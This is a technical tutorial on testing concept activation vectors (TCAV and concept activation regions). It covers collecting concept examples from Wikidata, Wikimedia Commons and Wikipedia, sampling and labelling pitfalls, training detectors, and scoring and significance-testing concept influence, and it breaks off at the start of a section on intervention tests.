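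A graph gives the user many definitions to try, and trying several raises the chance of finding an influence that isn't there. Fruit had 39 sub-concepts with enough pictures, so a user could accept or reject them in more than 500 billion (2^39) ways. If a concept has no influence and each test has a 5% chance of showing one by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests shows an influence is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Tests of overlapping definitions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5% if the definitions differed much.

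The simplest protection is to settle the definition before computing any scores. This fits the refinement procedure, because the user judges samples of pictures and doesn't need scores for that. But a surprising score sometimes helps her find a real mistake in the definition, such as an irrelevant sub-concept she had overlooked. She should be free to correct it, provided she also reports the score from before the correction.

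She should also record the main graph entry, the sub-concepts she accepted and rejected, and when she settled on them. A list of graph entries is easier to check than a folder of hand-picked pictures. A reader can go through twenty entries in a minute and ask why cottages are missing, but would struggle to notice their absence from 200 photographs. Readers won't know how many other definitions she tried, though, unless she logs those too.

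Reporting results for nearby definitions partly makes up for this. Ruth could give the scores for "building", for "house" with all its sub-concepts, and for "house" without cottages. If they are similar, her choice made little difference. If only her version shows an influence, readers will know how narrow the claim is. The claim might still be true and interesting, since the network could be responding to family homes rather than buildings in general. Scores also vary with the sample of pictures, so small differences between definitions mean little.

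These precautions require little beyond some extra computing. It is unclear how much users need them, because none of the three studies with people tested whether users drift towards the explanation they expected.

### What a graph cannot express

Users can choose only from the entries already in the knowledge graph. There is no entry for "houses like the ones in my village", or for one company's idea of a photograph that suits its brand. A contested concept may have an entry, but people will still disagree about what it should cover. If Wikidata lists certain foods as healthy, a user with stricter standards still has to review the list and remove some of them.

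Disagreements about degree are harder to handle. A user who means slapstick by "funny" may find an entry for slapstick, but no entry marks how much violence in a film is too much for her. Some conditions also concern the photograph more than the things in it. One definition of "healthy food" from the study by Wang and colleagues excluded pictures in which food was not the main subject, such as pictures of people shopping in a grocery aisle. A "depicts" link to a food does not by itself show whether food is the main subject.

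In such cases the user has to supply or edit the examples herself, though the graph can still provide a starting set. For "healthy food", she could use the graph's entries for salads and fruit to collect pictures, then delete the ones that don't fit her idea. After that, the list of entries no longer fully defines the concept.

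## Collecting example images and sentences

Once the user has chosen an entry and its sub-concepts, a program can collect the examples. Tětková and colleagues take pictures from Wikimedia Commons and sentences from Wikipedia.

### Depicts statements

Commons holds over 118 million files. For years volunteers described them only in ordinary text, mostly English, through file names, descriptions and categories. Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, describe a newer system in which volunteers attach statements that a computer can read. Each statement pairs a property with a value. The property "depicts" (P180) says what a file shows, and its value is a Wikidata item. One of their examples is a photograph of a helicopter:

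```
this file -- depicts (P180) --> Boeing CH-47 Chinook (Q209613)
```

A file can have several depicts statements or none. A search for "helicopter" has to find this photograph even though nobody tagged it "helicopter", so the program also needs Wikidata's hierarchy.

### The query

Two short queries find pictures of fruit. This one goes to Wikidata's query service and lists everything that counts as fruit:

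```
SELECT DISTINCT ?item WHERE {
  ?item wdt:P31?/wdt:P279* wd:Q3314483 .
}
```

The top line requests a list without repeats. The middle line describes a path from an item to fruit (Q3314483). The question mark makes the first link, "instance of" (P31), optional. Any number of "subclass of" links (P279) can follow, including none, so the list also contains fruit itself.

The question mark after P31 is easy to leave out. Wikimedia Commons' *SPARQL query service/queries/examples* includes a query for roses and their subclasses that omits it. That query requires exactly one "instance of" link, so it skips any kind of rose that editors have recorded only as a subclass.

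The list then goes into a query on the Commons service:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?file ?image WHERE {
  VALUES ?item { wd:Q3314483 wd:Q89 wd:Q13184 }
  ?file wdt:P180 ?item ;
        schema:url ?image .
}
```

DISTINCT makes sure a picture tagged with both apple and berry appears only once. The VALUES line holds the items to look for, shortened here to fruit, apple and berry. The next line finds every file that depicts one of them, and the line after gets the image's address. A user who doesn't want berries can delete Q13184 and any kinds of berry from the VALUES line. If the list runs to thousands of items, a program can send it in batches.

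Many example queries end with a line such as LIMIT 1000. This returns whichever files the service finds first, which may all come from one photographer's upload. Tětková and colleagues instead collect the full list and sample from it at random, which is safer.

### Access to the query services

The Commons query service requires a login, unlike Wikidata's. By December 2021, volunteers had asked Wikimedia to drop this requirement. Their request, *Remove authentication from Wikimedia Commons Query Services (WCQS)*, was still open in March 2026 on Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's staff and volunteers track software work. Logging in is simple in a browser but awkward for a script. One volunteer who uses Pywikibot, a Python library for Wikimedia sites, reports on Phabricator that its login silently stops working after some weeks.

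The Commons query service may be shut down. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Figure out the future of Wikimedia Commons Query Service (WCQS)*, a staff member puts its traffic at less than one query a minute and proposes either fixing it or closing it. A volunteer marked the discussion as stalled in November 2025. Users can avoid the service's login by querying QLever's copy of the Commons data, which can be months old, or by downloading the full data from Wikimedia.

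The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikimedia volunteers, reports that in January 2026 Wikimedia finished moving Wikidata's records of scholarly articles, about a third of all items, into a separate graph. A search for fruit doesn't need those records, but Wikimedia switched off the old combined service on 20 January, according to a log on Wikimedia Phabricator, so scripts that still use it will fail. Wikidata's access rules require programs to identify themselves, avoid sending too many requests at once, and pause when they receive the error "429 Too Many Requests".

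### Sentences from Wikipedia

For text, the program starts from the Wikipedia article about the concept and takes these steps:

1. Split the article into sentences.
2. Discard sentences shorter than 50 characters or longer than 500.
3. If too few remain, add random sentences from articles about the concept's subclasses and instances.
4. For the negative examples, pick more than 25,000 articles at random and draw sentences from them.

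The length limits remove headings and fragments, but also short, clear sentences such as "Apples are edible fruits."

Step 3 applies only when the main article is too short, so one long article can supply the whole set. A detector for "sport" might then learn from 200 sentences about the history and governing bodies of sport, none of which describe a match. A user who wants more variety could take sentences from the sub-concepts' articles even when the main article is long enough.

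Many sentences in an article don't express its topic. An article about minivans might include the sentence "The company moved production to a new factory the following year." The network receives only that sentence, which doesn't show that the subject is minivans. If there are many such sentences, the detector may learn the vocabulary of car manufacturing instead of the concept of a minivan.

Keeping only sentences that contain the word "minivan" would solve this, but the detector could then succeed by recognising the word alone, and might miss a sentence about a "people carrier". To find out how serious the original problem is, the user can give someone 50 random sentences without the article's title and ask which are about minivans.

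Wikipedia's style also differs from that of the text the study's classifiers take as input. Go Emotions consists of Reddit comments, and the "emotion" dataset of tweets. A detector trained on encyclopedia sentences about sport may not recognise the topic in an online complaint about last night's game.

### How many examples there are

For the five everyday concepts that Tětková and colleagues compared, Commons had between two and 29 times as many pictures as the hand-labelled Pascal VOC. The gap was largest for cats, with 31,158 pictures against 1,080, and smallest for bottles, with 1,590 against 706. The counts for the main concepts and some of their sub-concepts are much more uneven:

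| Concept | Commons images | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| sport | 22,558 | 609,456 |
| cycling | 450 | 8,688 |
| gymnastics | 183 | 530 |
| fruit | 1,818 | 2,266 |
| apple | 1,431 | 313 |
| berry | 192 | 119 |
| motor vehicle | 29,653 | 57,504 |
| minivan | 156 | 157 |
| tow truck | 128 | 55 |

These numbers reflect what volunteers have photographed, tagged and written about. Apple has more than four times as many pictures as sentences, while cycling has about 19 times as many sentences as pictures.

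### Sampling from an uneven tree

If all the apple and berry pictures are among the 1,818 pictures of fruit, and none shows both, apples appear in 79% of them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 157 pictures of apples, 21 of berries and 22 of other fruit, so the detector for "fruit" would mostly be a detector for apples.

We can see the effect in the simplest linear detector, which points from the average activation of the negative examples to the average activation of the positive ones. In a random sample, each sub-concept contributes to the positive average in proportion to its number of pictures, so apples have a weight of 0.79. If the program instead takes the same number of pictures from each of the 39 sub-concepts in the image experiments, apples have a weight of 1/39, or about 0.03. A set of 200 would contain about five pictures of each. Detectors trained in other ways don't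 use the averages directly, but they also tend to favour whichever sub-concepts fill most of the set.

Equal sampling gives rare fruits as much weight as common ones, which may not be what the user means by "fruit". The weights also depend on how finely the graph divides each branch. If the graph lists ten kinds of citrus fruit but has only one entry for apples, citrus fruits will have ten times the weight of apples. Capping the number of pictures from each sub-concept is a reasonable compromise. With a cap of 20, apples could make up no more than a tenth of a set of 200.

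Searching only for the parent concept is also not enough. Each of the 39 sub-concepts of fruit had at least 50 pictures. Together with the known counts for apple and berry, that makes at least 3,473 pictures, nearly twice the 1,818 found for fruit. Some pictures probably count towards several sub-concepts. But the sub-concepts come from WordNet, while the search for "fruit" follows Wikidata's links, so it may also miss fruits that are classified elsewhere in Wikidata. Searching for each accepted sub-concept separately avoids this problem and lets a program sample equally from each.

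If the classifier sorts supermarket photographs that mostly show apples, an example set made up mostly of apples may be appropriate. If the user wants to know about fruit in general, it is better to sample each kind of fruit equally or cap the number of examples of each. In either case, the user should measure how often the detector recognises each sub-concept, because a "fruit" detector that finds nearly every apple but misses most bananas has learned too narrow a concept.

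### Wrong tags

The best measurement of tag accuracy comes from a tool that Wikimedia has since shut down. The tool used Google's image-recognition service to suggest depicts statements, which volunteers could accept or skip. Volunteers complained about the results, so in 2023 a member of Wikimedia's team rated a random sample of 1,000 accepted tags. *Evaluate 'depicts' annotations added via CAT*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, reports that 734 were bad, 180 were acceptable and 86 were good.

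These ratings are harsher than a concept set requires. Many of the tags rated bad were unhelpful for people searching Commons, such as "plant" on a picture already tagged "oak", but that picture is still a good example of a plant. One commenter thought 425 of the tags were good. The 112 tags for things that were not in the picture are the most worrying for a concept set. Another 18 used a word in the wrong sense, such as the mathematical "slope" for a hill.

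Another 149 tags correctly named something incidental, such as "road surface" on a photograph of a car. These tags can still mislead a detector, which may learn to recognize cars instead of road surfaces if most pictures tagged "road surface" are of cars.

One person rated the whole sample, which came from one tool, so we can't apply these percentages to tags that volunteers write themselves. Wikimedia turned the tool off in September 2023. A volunteer's program later reversed 1,291,250 of the tool's 1,488,983 edits, according to Wikimedia Commons' *User:SchlurcherBot/Mass revert computer-aided tagging*. The study by Tětková and colleagues appeared in April 2024, so its picture counts may include pictures found through these tags, and the same search today could give different numbers.

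Wrong tags are easy to find by looking at the pictures. If 11% of the tags were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain five or six mistakes on average. If the sample contains none, the true rate is probably below 6%. The user can delete the mistakes or, if there are too many, choose a different entry.

### Missing tags

Most pictures on Commons have no depicts statement, so the search cannot find them. Wikimedia Commons' *Depiction guidelines* reports that more than 12 million files had one in May 2023, roughly a tenth of the archive's present size. Wikimedia later moved the field for these statements to a more prominent place in the upload form. The share of new files with a depicts statement then rose from under 10% to about 25%, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate if "depicts" in the describe page on UW is resulting in more or better statements*.

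Volunteers also disagree about what to tag. Yu and McDonald interviewed 16 of them about the tagging tool. One had photographed a Putnam's jumping spider and said people could tag it as that species, as a jumping spider, as a spider or as an animal. Another complained that somebody had tagged his picture of a tree with "Seattle".

This disagreement causes more missed examples for narrow concepts than for broad ones. A search for "house" will find a picture of a cottage whether its tag is "house" or "cottage", because the program follows links down to narrower concepts, but a search for "cottage" will miss the picture if its only tag is "house". This may explain some of the low counts in the table.

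For animals and plants, the query also has to follow "parent taxon" (P171), because Wikidata uses it instead of "subclass of" to link a species to its broader group. A search for "spider" that follows only P31 and P279 would miss the jumping spider if it were tagged only with its species.

The program misses pictures that lack the relevant tags, and the pictures it does collect don't show that others are missing. The user may still notice the problem if the count is surprisingly low or a common sub-concept is absent. She can then search Commons by keyword or category and add pictures by hand, but this brings back the ambiguity that Q-numbers were meant to remove.

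### Pictures unlike the classifier's own

Images with a "depicts" statement can be paintings, drawings, postage stamps or scanned pages as well as photographs. If the classifier works on photographs, the non-photographs may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Keeping only JPEG files removes most diagrams, but not photographs of paintings.

Photographs can also be unsuitable because they look unlike the classifier's usual inputs. Commons collects pictures for educational use, so many show one object clearly in the centre, while a classifier for a shop's security cameras receives dark pictures taken from above. The user can compare a page of the collected pictures with a page of the classifier's usual inputs. If she can immediately tell which is which, the detector will probably do worse on the classifier's inputs than on the Commons pictures.

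Large uploads cause related problems. One contributor to the discussion about the Commons query service had uploaded more than five million files. If half of the pictures of a concept come from one series, they may share a background, a camera or a watermark. Near-identical pictures can also end up in both the training and test data, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is. Limiting the number of pictures from each uploader helps with both problems.

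### Negative examples that contain the concept

For each source, Tětková and colleagues draw negative images at random from unrelated classes in that same source. If the positive examples came from Commons and the negatives from Pascal VOC, the detector could separate them by image quality or style without learning anything about the concept.

Random pictures sometimes contain the concept. This is rare for tow trucks but common for trees, people or sky. Excluding pictures with the tag "tree" helps only a little, because most pictures that show a tree don't have that tag.

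Suppose that 20% of the negatives for "tree" show trees, and that a perfect detector recognises them all. On equal numbers of positives and negatives, its measured accuracy would be only 90%, because a fifth of the negatives would be counted as errors. The simplest linear detector uses the direction from the average negative to the average positive. If the trees in the negatives looked like those in the positives, the two averages would move closer together, but the direction would hardly change. In practice, the trees often look different. The positives might show single trees in a field and the negatives trees along a street, so the detector would learn to ignore street trees.

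The user can find these cases by sorting the negatives by the detector's score and looking at the highest-scoring ones. If they show trees, she should remove them and train again. If they show something else, such as green hills, the detector is confusing it with trees, and she should keep those pictures.

### Siblings as negative examples

If the negative examples are random photographs, an apple detector may only need to recognise a close-up of food. The user can make the task harder by training the detector against pears, bananas and oranges, which the graph lists as other sub-concepts of fruit. Kim and colleagues describe a similar method, in which the negative examples for "striped" are pictures of other patterns.

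We can think of the average activation for apples as a sum of three parts:

```
apples  =  what all pictures share  +  what fruits share  +  what only apples have
```

Subtracting the average of random pictures leaves both what fruits share and what only apples have. Subtracting the average of other fruits removes most of the shared part and leaves mainly what only apples have. If the shared part is large, the two resulting detectors can point in quite different directions.

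The choice between random and sibling negatives also changes what the result means. Suppose a network has a class "fruit bowl". With random negatives, "apple" will probably show a strong influence, because any fruit would. With sibling negatives it may show none, because the kind of fruit in the bowl doesn't affect the network's output. Both results would be correct, but a reader who doesn't know which negatives the user chose could easily misread either.

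Sibling negatives have drawbacks. Fruits often appear together, so pictures of pears will contain apples more often than random pictures do. Some sub-concepts have too few pictures. Since each concept has different siblings, scores for apple and minivan are not comparable. Tětková and colleagues used only random negatives, which suits their comparison between concepts. For a question about one concept, training one detector with sibling negatives and another with random ones, then reporting both results, would be sensible.

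### File licences

Files on Commons are free to reuse, but many licences set conditions, such as giving credit. According to haykranen.nl's *This is how you easily get licensing and credit details for free images*, a proper credit names the licence and links to its text and to the original file. Public domain pictures do not legally require credit. A licence covers only copyright, so it doesn't show that a person in a photograph agreed to appear in a dataset.

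Licence conditions matter most when a researcher publishes the concept set or prints examples from it. Wikimedia Commons has structured fields for the licence (P275), the creator (P170) and the copyright status (P6216), which a program can save with each picture. It should also save each file's identifier, which starts with M, so that others can find the same pictures even after editors have changed the tags.

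### ImageNet as a source

ImageNet sorts photographs by WordNet synset, so a user whose concept comes from WordNet can skip Wikidata and Commons. Human workers checked the labels. The classes in the widely used 1,000-class version are similar in size, so photographs of apples don't outnumber those of other fruits as they do on Commons. But many WordNet synsets have no photographs in ImageNet.

The photographs do not always fit the synset either. *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) points out several mismatches and warns that they are a problem when using the WordNet or Wikidata hierarchy as background knowledge for image classification. Users who rely on a synset's definition should therefore check its photographs too.

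A more serious problem is that many image models were trained on ImageNet, including both in the study by Tětková and colleagues. A network can separate its training photographs more cleanly than new ones, because it was trained to separate them. A "banana" detector that uses those photographs may look very accurate without showing how well the network represents bananas it hasn't seen. Comparisons between concepts also become unfair if the training data included the examples of one concept but not those of another.

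ImageNet's validation photographs, which developers normally keep out of training, avoid this problem. There are only 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, which is enough for a broad concept like fruit but too few for a single kind of fruit. Commons pictures are also a reasonable choice for a model trained only on ImageNet. They are less suitable for newer models, whose developers collected images from across the web and may well have included Commons.

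The text experiments have a similar weakness. The training data for both BERT and RoBERTa included English Wikipedia, so it probably contained many of the example sentences. This matters less than it would for an image classifier, because the models were trained to fill in missing words rather than sort sentences by topic. A user could still check whether it affects the results by using Wikipedia's page histories to find sentences added after the model's training data was collected.

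## Training a concept detector and scoring its influence on a class

Suppose a user has collected 200 pictures of apples and 200 random pictures, and wants to know whether apples influence a network's score for "fruit bowl". She first needs the network's activations for all 400 pictures at one layer. If that layer's output is a grid, as it often is in image networks, she flattens each picture's grid into a list of numbers.

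Random pictures are easy to get, so she could end up with far more of them than apple pictures. If she had nine for every apple picture, a detector that always output "no apple" would be right 90% of the time. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that extreme imbalance makes a detector's accuracy misleading for this reason.

### The concept activation vector

A linear detector multiplies each number in the activation a by a weight, adds up the results (this sum is the dot product, written w · a) and adds a constant b. If the total is above zero, the detector reports that the concept is present. The CAV, perpendicular to the detector's boundary, is the list of weights w scaled to length 1:

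```
detector:   w · a + b > 0   means "concept present"
CAV:        v = w / ‖w‖
```

There are three common ways to find w. In the formulas below, y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The λ term keeps the weights small, so the detector is less likely to fit quirks of the sample.

```
hinge loss:            minimise  average of max(0, 1 − y(w · a + b))  +  λ‖w‖²
logistic loss:         minimise  average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · a + b)))  +  λ‖w‖²
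difference of means:   w = mean of positives − mean of negatives
```

The hinge loss is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary, so the examples near the boundary determine its position. A linear detector trained with this loss is a linear support vector machine (SVM). The original TCAV software uses a linear SVM by default, as do Tětková and colleagues, so it suits anyone who wants to compare results with published ones.

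The logistic loss gives every example some weight, and the detector's output can be read as a probability that the concept is present. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, use this loss for their main proofs because it is easier to analyse.

The difference of means requires only two averages and no training. *ConEx* (2026), which makes saliency maps for concepts, uses it and cites Martin and Weller's 2019 finding that it withstands perturbations better than an SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it to people who need a stable vector.

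### How much faster the simple method is

*FastCAV* is a version of the difference of means that uses the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the positive ones. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the overall average lies halfway between the two groups' averages, so this vector has the same direction as the difference of means.

The paper compares this with the hinge-loss SVM on eight image networks, using 60 positive and 60 random pictures per detector. *FastCAV* was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at best. (Wenkmann and Garreau repeat the average as a comparison with logistic regression, but the baseline was the SVM.) Accuracy on new pictures was about the same. These are the results for four of the networks, averaged over layers:

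| Network | Time per CAV, SVM | Time per CAV, *FastCAV* | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, *FastCAV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 50.5 s | 1.1 s | 81% | 82% |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 69.0 s | 1.9 s | 86% | 87% |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 301.6 s | 6.1 s | 88% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 269.6 s | 5.5 s | 93% | 90% |

The saving matters because a thorough study needs many detectors. For the 39 kinds of fruit in the image experiments by Tětková and colleagues, testing 12 layers with 500 random negative sets each would require 234,000 detectors. At the speeds measured for ViT-B/16, computing them would take about 137 days with the SVM and three days with *FastCAV*.

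A smaller comparison in the same paper included logistic regression, which took 2 to 16 times as long as the SVM. Logistic regression was more accurate than *FastCAV* on some networks (92% against 89% on ResNet50) and less accurate on others (89% against 95% on Inception-v3).

Some individual results are much worse than the averages. At one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy and *FastCAV* with 55%, barely better than guessing. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, though *FastCAV* was the better method in most of those cases. The methods find the same direction only under strong assumptions, one of which is that each group of activations spreads equally in all directions. If both groups instead vary enormously in one activation value and differ reliably only in another, a chance gap in the first value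 can dominate the difference of means, while the SVM can learn to ignore it.

### A good detector can give a poor direction

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an objection by Pahde and colleagues that the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect a concept can pick up noise and so point away from the concept.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with both the amount of apple in the picture and the picture's brightness, and the second rises with brightness alone. The best apple detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding an apple to a picture changes only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

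The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions. If the class score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first number and 0.4 for each unit of the second, a step along (1, 0) raises the score by 0.2, while a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 0.2. A user relying on the more accurate detector would conclude that apples lower the class score.

Pahde and colleagues instead look for the direction in which activations change with the concept. When the labels are yes or no, this direction is the difference of means. That is a good reason to prefer it for scoring, provided it also separates new examples reasonably well. If it is far less accurate than an SVM on the same pictures, the user should not rely on it.

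### When the concept needs a curved region

Sometimes no flat boundary will work. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Such a network has good reason to keep the four animals apart, but no particular reason to put the two striped ones on the same side. We can imagine the average activations like this:

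```
tiger (1, 1)       lion (1, −1)
cow (−1, 1)        zebra (−1, −1)
```

No straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The difference of means gives no direction, because both pairs average to (0, 0).

The concept activation region (CAR) handles this by measuring closeness. The radial-basis kernel is a number that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

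```
k(a, c) = exp(−γ ‖a − c‖²)
```

A larger γ makes it fall faster. For any activation, we can average its closeness to the positive examples and subtract its average closeness to the negative ones. Where the result is positive, striped examples are denser. At the tiger's position, with γ = 1, the result is about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, and it is the same at the zebra's. The striped region therefore consists of two separate patches. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit an SVM with this kernel, which needs to keep only some of the examples and weights them:

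```
CAR = all activations a for which   Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(a, aᵢ) + b > 0
```

CARs and CAVs were tested on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. Each detector was trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples, then tested on 100 new ones. CARs, which have curved boundaries, were substantially more accurate than CAVs, especially in the last layers. Activations in those layers contain fewer numbers, which makes it harder for a CAV's flat boundary to separate the two groups.

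The test favoured curved regions. The concepts were features that go with particular classes, such as a loop in a handwritten digit, so the examples probably formed clusters by class, as in the tiger example. A concept like "fruit" may also form clusters, with apples in one place and bananas in another. But if the negative examples are random pictures, all the fruit clusters could still lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Clusters are more likely to be a problem for a flat boundary when the negative examples show closely related concepts.

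The user can choose between a CAV and a CAR by training both and comparing their accuracy on new examples. If their accuracy is close, the CAV is more useful, because a CAR has no single direction to step along. The CAR is also slower with large sets. Wenkmann and Garreau found that its computing time rises with the square of the number of random examples, rather than in proportion to it as with the linear methods.

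### Choosing the layer

The same concept can be easy to detect at one layer of a network and hard at another. Kim and colleagues found that detectors for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. *FastCAV* tested texture concepts across the layers of a ResNet50. "Wave" was the easiest to detect in the first of the network's four blocks but only the 32nd easiest in the last, while "lined" stayed among the easiest throughout.

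A concept's influence on the class also varies by layer. Kim and colleagues found that stripes affected the zebra score in earlier layers, while the influence of a person's race on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. They consider scores from layers close to the output a more direct measure of influence on the prediction.

Tětková and colleagues trained detectors at every layer and found that those at early layers were generally less accurate. They advise treating explanations from those layers with caution, and redefining or dropping any concept the detector cannot recognise well.

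The detector's accuracy must be measured on pictures it was not trained on. A late layer of ViT-B/16 produces about 150,000 numbers per picture, so a flat boundary can split 120 pictures into almost any two groups, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned the concept. Tětková and colleagues set aside 20% of their examples for testing.

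It is sensible to pick the layers by held-out accuracy before computing any class scores, and then report the result for each layer picked. Looking at the scores first and keeping the layer with the most striking score creates the same problem as repeatedly redefining the concept.

### From a vector to a TCAV score

The detector shows only that the network's activations differ when apples are present. To measure the effect on "fruit bowl", the user needs the gradient of the class score, which lists how fast the score changes as each number in the activation increases. Standard software computes it without changing the network. Kim and colleagues use the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability.

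The sensitivity S is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. It is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

```
S(x) = (gradient of the class score at the activation of x) · v

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)
```

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The apple pictures have an average activation of (3, 1) and the random pictures (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), which has length √5, or about 2.236. Dividing by the length gives the CAV, (0.894, −0.447). The user then takes five photographs of fruit bowls:

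| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.447 − 0.089 | 0.358 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.089 − 0.179 | −0.089 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.268 + 0.045 | 0.313 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.179 − 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.089 − 0.089 | −0.179 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. This means that a small step towards "apple" would raise the score for "fruit bowl" for 60% of these photographs. It does not mean that apples account for 60% of the decision, or that 60% of the photographs contain apples.

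The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity, so 0.6 also doesn't measure how strong the effect is. If the first photograph's gradient were 100 times larger, the score would still be 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes as well. A simple way would be to report the average sensitivity, which is 0.107 here, next to the TCAV score, and this takes little extra work.

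A score of 0.6 is also close to 0.5, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe as no consistent effect. If the signs were coin flips, three or more of the five would be positive half the time. A score near 0 would mean the concept consistently counts against the class. A score of 0.5 does not prove the concept is irrelevant, because the concept could greatly raise the class score for half the photographs and greatly lower it for the other half.

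A random direction can get an extreme TCAV score by chance even when more photographs are added, because photographs of the same class often have similar gradients. In many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. The gradient with respect to that layer is then the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, even for a random direction.

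### What the CAR score measures instead

A CAR has no direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define a different score. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region:

```
TCAR score = (number of class inputs inside the CAR) / (number of class inputs)
```

If 90 of 100 zebra photographs fall inside the "striped" region, the TCAR score is 0.9. The formula does not include the class score, so a network could represent stripes perfectly, make no use of them in classification, and still have a TCAR score of 1.

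Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the true share of each class's inputs that show the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was higher for TCAR in all three networks:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully, which is fair if "association" means how often the two occur together. They give as an example of a TCAV error that it linked yellow wings to American crows, which do not have them. But TCAV measures whether a step towards "yellow wings" would raise the crow score, and a badly trained network might respond that way. A score that exactly reproduced the human labels could not reveal this fault. The user needs TCAV or an intervention to answer the fruit-bowl question, because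 TCAR can only show whether the network represents fruit bowls as containing apples.

### Testing the score against chance

Any two groups of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, and any vector produces a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole calculation many times, typically 500, each time with a new random negative set. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5:

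```
t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)
```

If the scores for "apple" average 0.6 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15, then t is 3.65. The threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 2.05, so the result is significant. With only five runs and the same average and spread, t would be 1.49, below the five-run threshold of 2.78. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses the 5% level and 30 vectors per concept, which take much less computation than 500.

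The test led Kim and colleagues to discard a misleading result from the zebra study. At one layer, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the score was not consistent across runs.

A result can be statistically significant even when the effect is trivial. With 500 runs and the same spread, an average score of only 0.52 is significant, with a t of 2.98. The user should therefore report the average as well as whether it passed the test. She also needs a stricter threshold if she tests many combinations of concept and layer. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for three concepts at 12 layers it lowers 5% to about 0.14%. Kim and colleagues use the same correction for two hypotheses.

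The test can also pass a meaningless concept, because only the negative pictures change between runs. Suppose someone labels 200 random photographs "apple", and by chance they contain slightly more sky than usual. Every run compares these same photographs with new ones, so every vector leans towards sky, and the scores may differ from 0.5 consistently enough to pass. To guard against this, the user can make several fake concepts from random pictures and score them too. If the score for real apples lies within the range of the fake ones, she has not found an effect. An average score that differs from 0.5 also doesn't show how much vectors and scores vary between samples.

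### Early results on images and text

Besides the zebra test, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score, which fit the network's known tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

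This result is more useful than finding that stripes matter for zebras, because it points to a possible cause of real errors. But Kim and colleagues did not correct the network and check whether the errors stopped.

*FastCAV* (2025) used a method that cuts photographs into patches and groups similar ones into concepts. For the class "lionfish", a striped fish, the top concept consisted of striped patches. Its TCAV score was 0.78 with *FastCAV* and 0.73 with the SVM, so the choice of detector made little difference. The gap was larger for the top "police van" concept, at 0.88 against 0.78.

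There is less evidence for text. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) applied the method to a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using the 2011 IMDB dataset. They defined the concepts with hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives and computed CAVs at two layers. They trained 50 vectors for each size of random set, from 10 to 300 texts. As with images, the vectors varied less as the random sets grew, but the TCAV scores in most settings did not become steadier.

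The experiment was designed to measure stability, so it shows that the procedure works in practice on text, but not that it yields new insights into a text classifier. The concept "positive adjectives" is also almost the same as the class "positive review". A topic such as "horror" or "sport" would be a harder test, because a film's topic should not decide whether the review is favourable.

### Sensitivity and causal use

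A positive sensitivity means that the class score would rise if the activation moved slightly along the CAV. It does not show that apples in real pictures move the activation that way, or that the network relied on apples to classify a particular picture. A picture of a bowl of lemons can have a positive sensitivity to "apple" even though it contains no apples. The detector may also have learned a feature that often appears with apples, and the sensitivity would then measure that feature's influence.

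The TCAV score can also understate a concept's influence. Suppose the score for "fruit bowl" rises with the amount of apple and then levels off. For a bowl full of apples, a small step doesn't change the class score, so S is zero and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score. Yet removing the apples might make the class score fall sharply.

Intervention tests make a change of realistic size and record what happens to the output. One kind changes the activation. In the two-number example, a photograph with the activation (3, 1) lies 2.236 units further along the CAV than the average random picture. Moving it back by that amount gives:

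```
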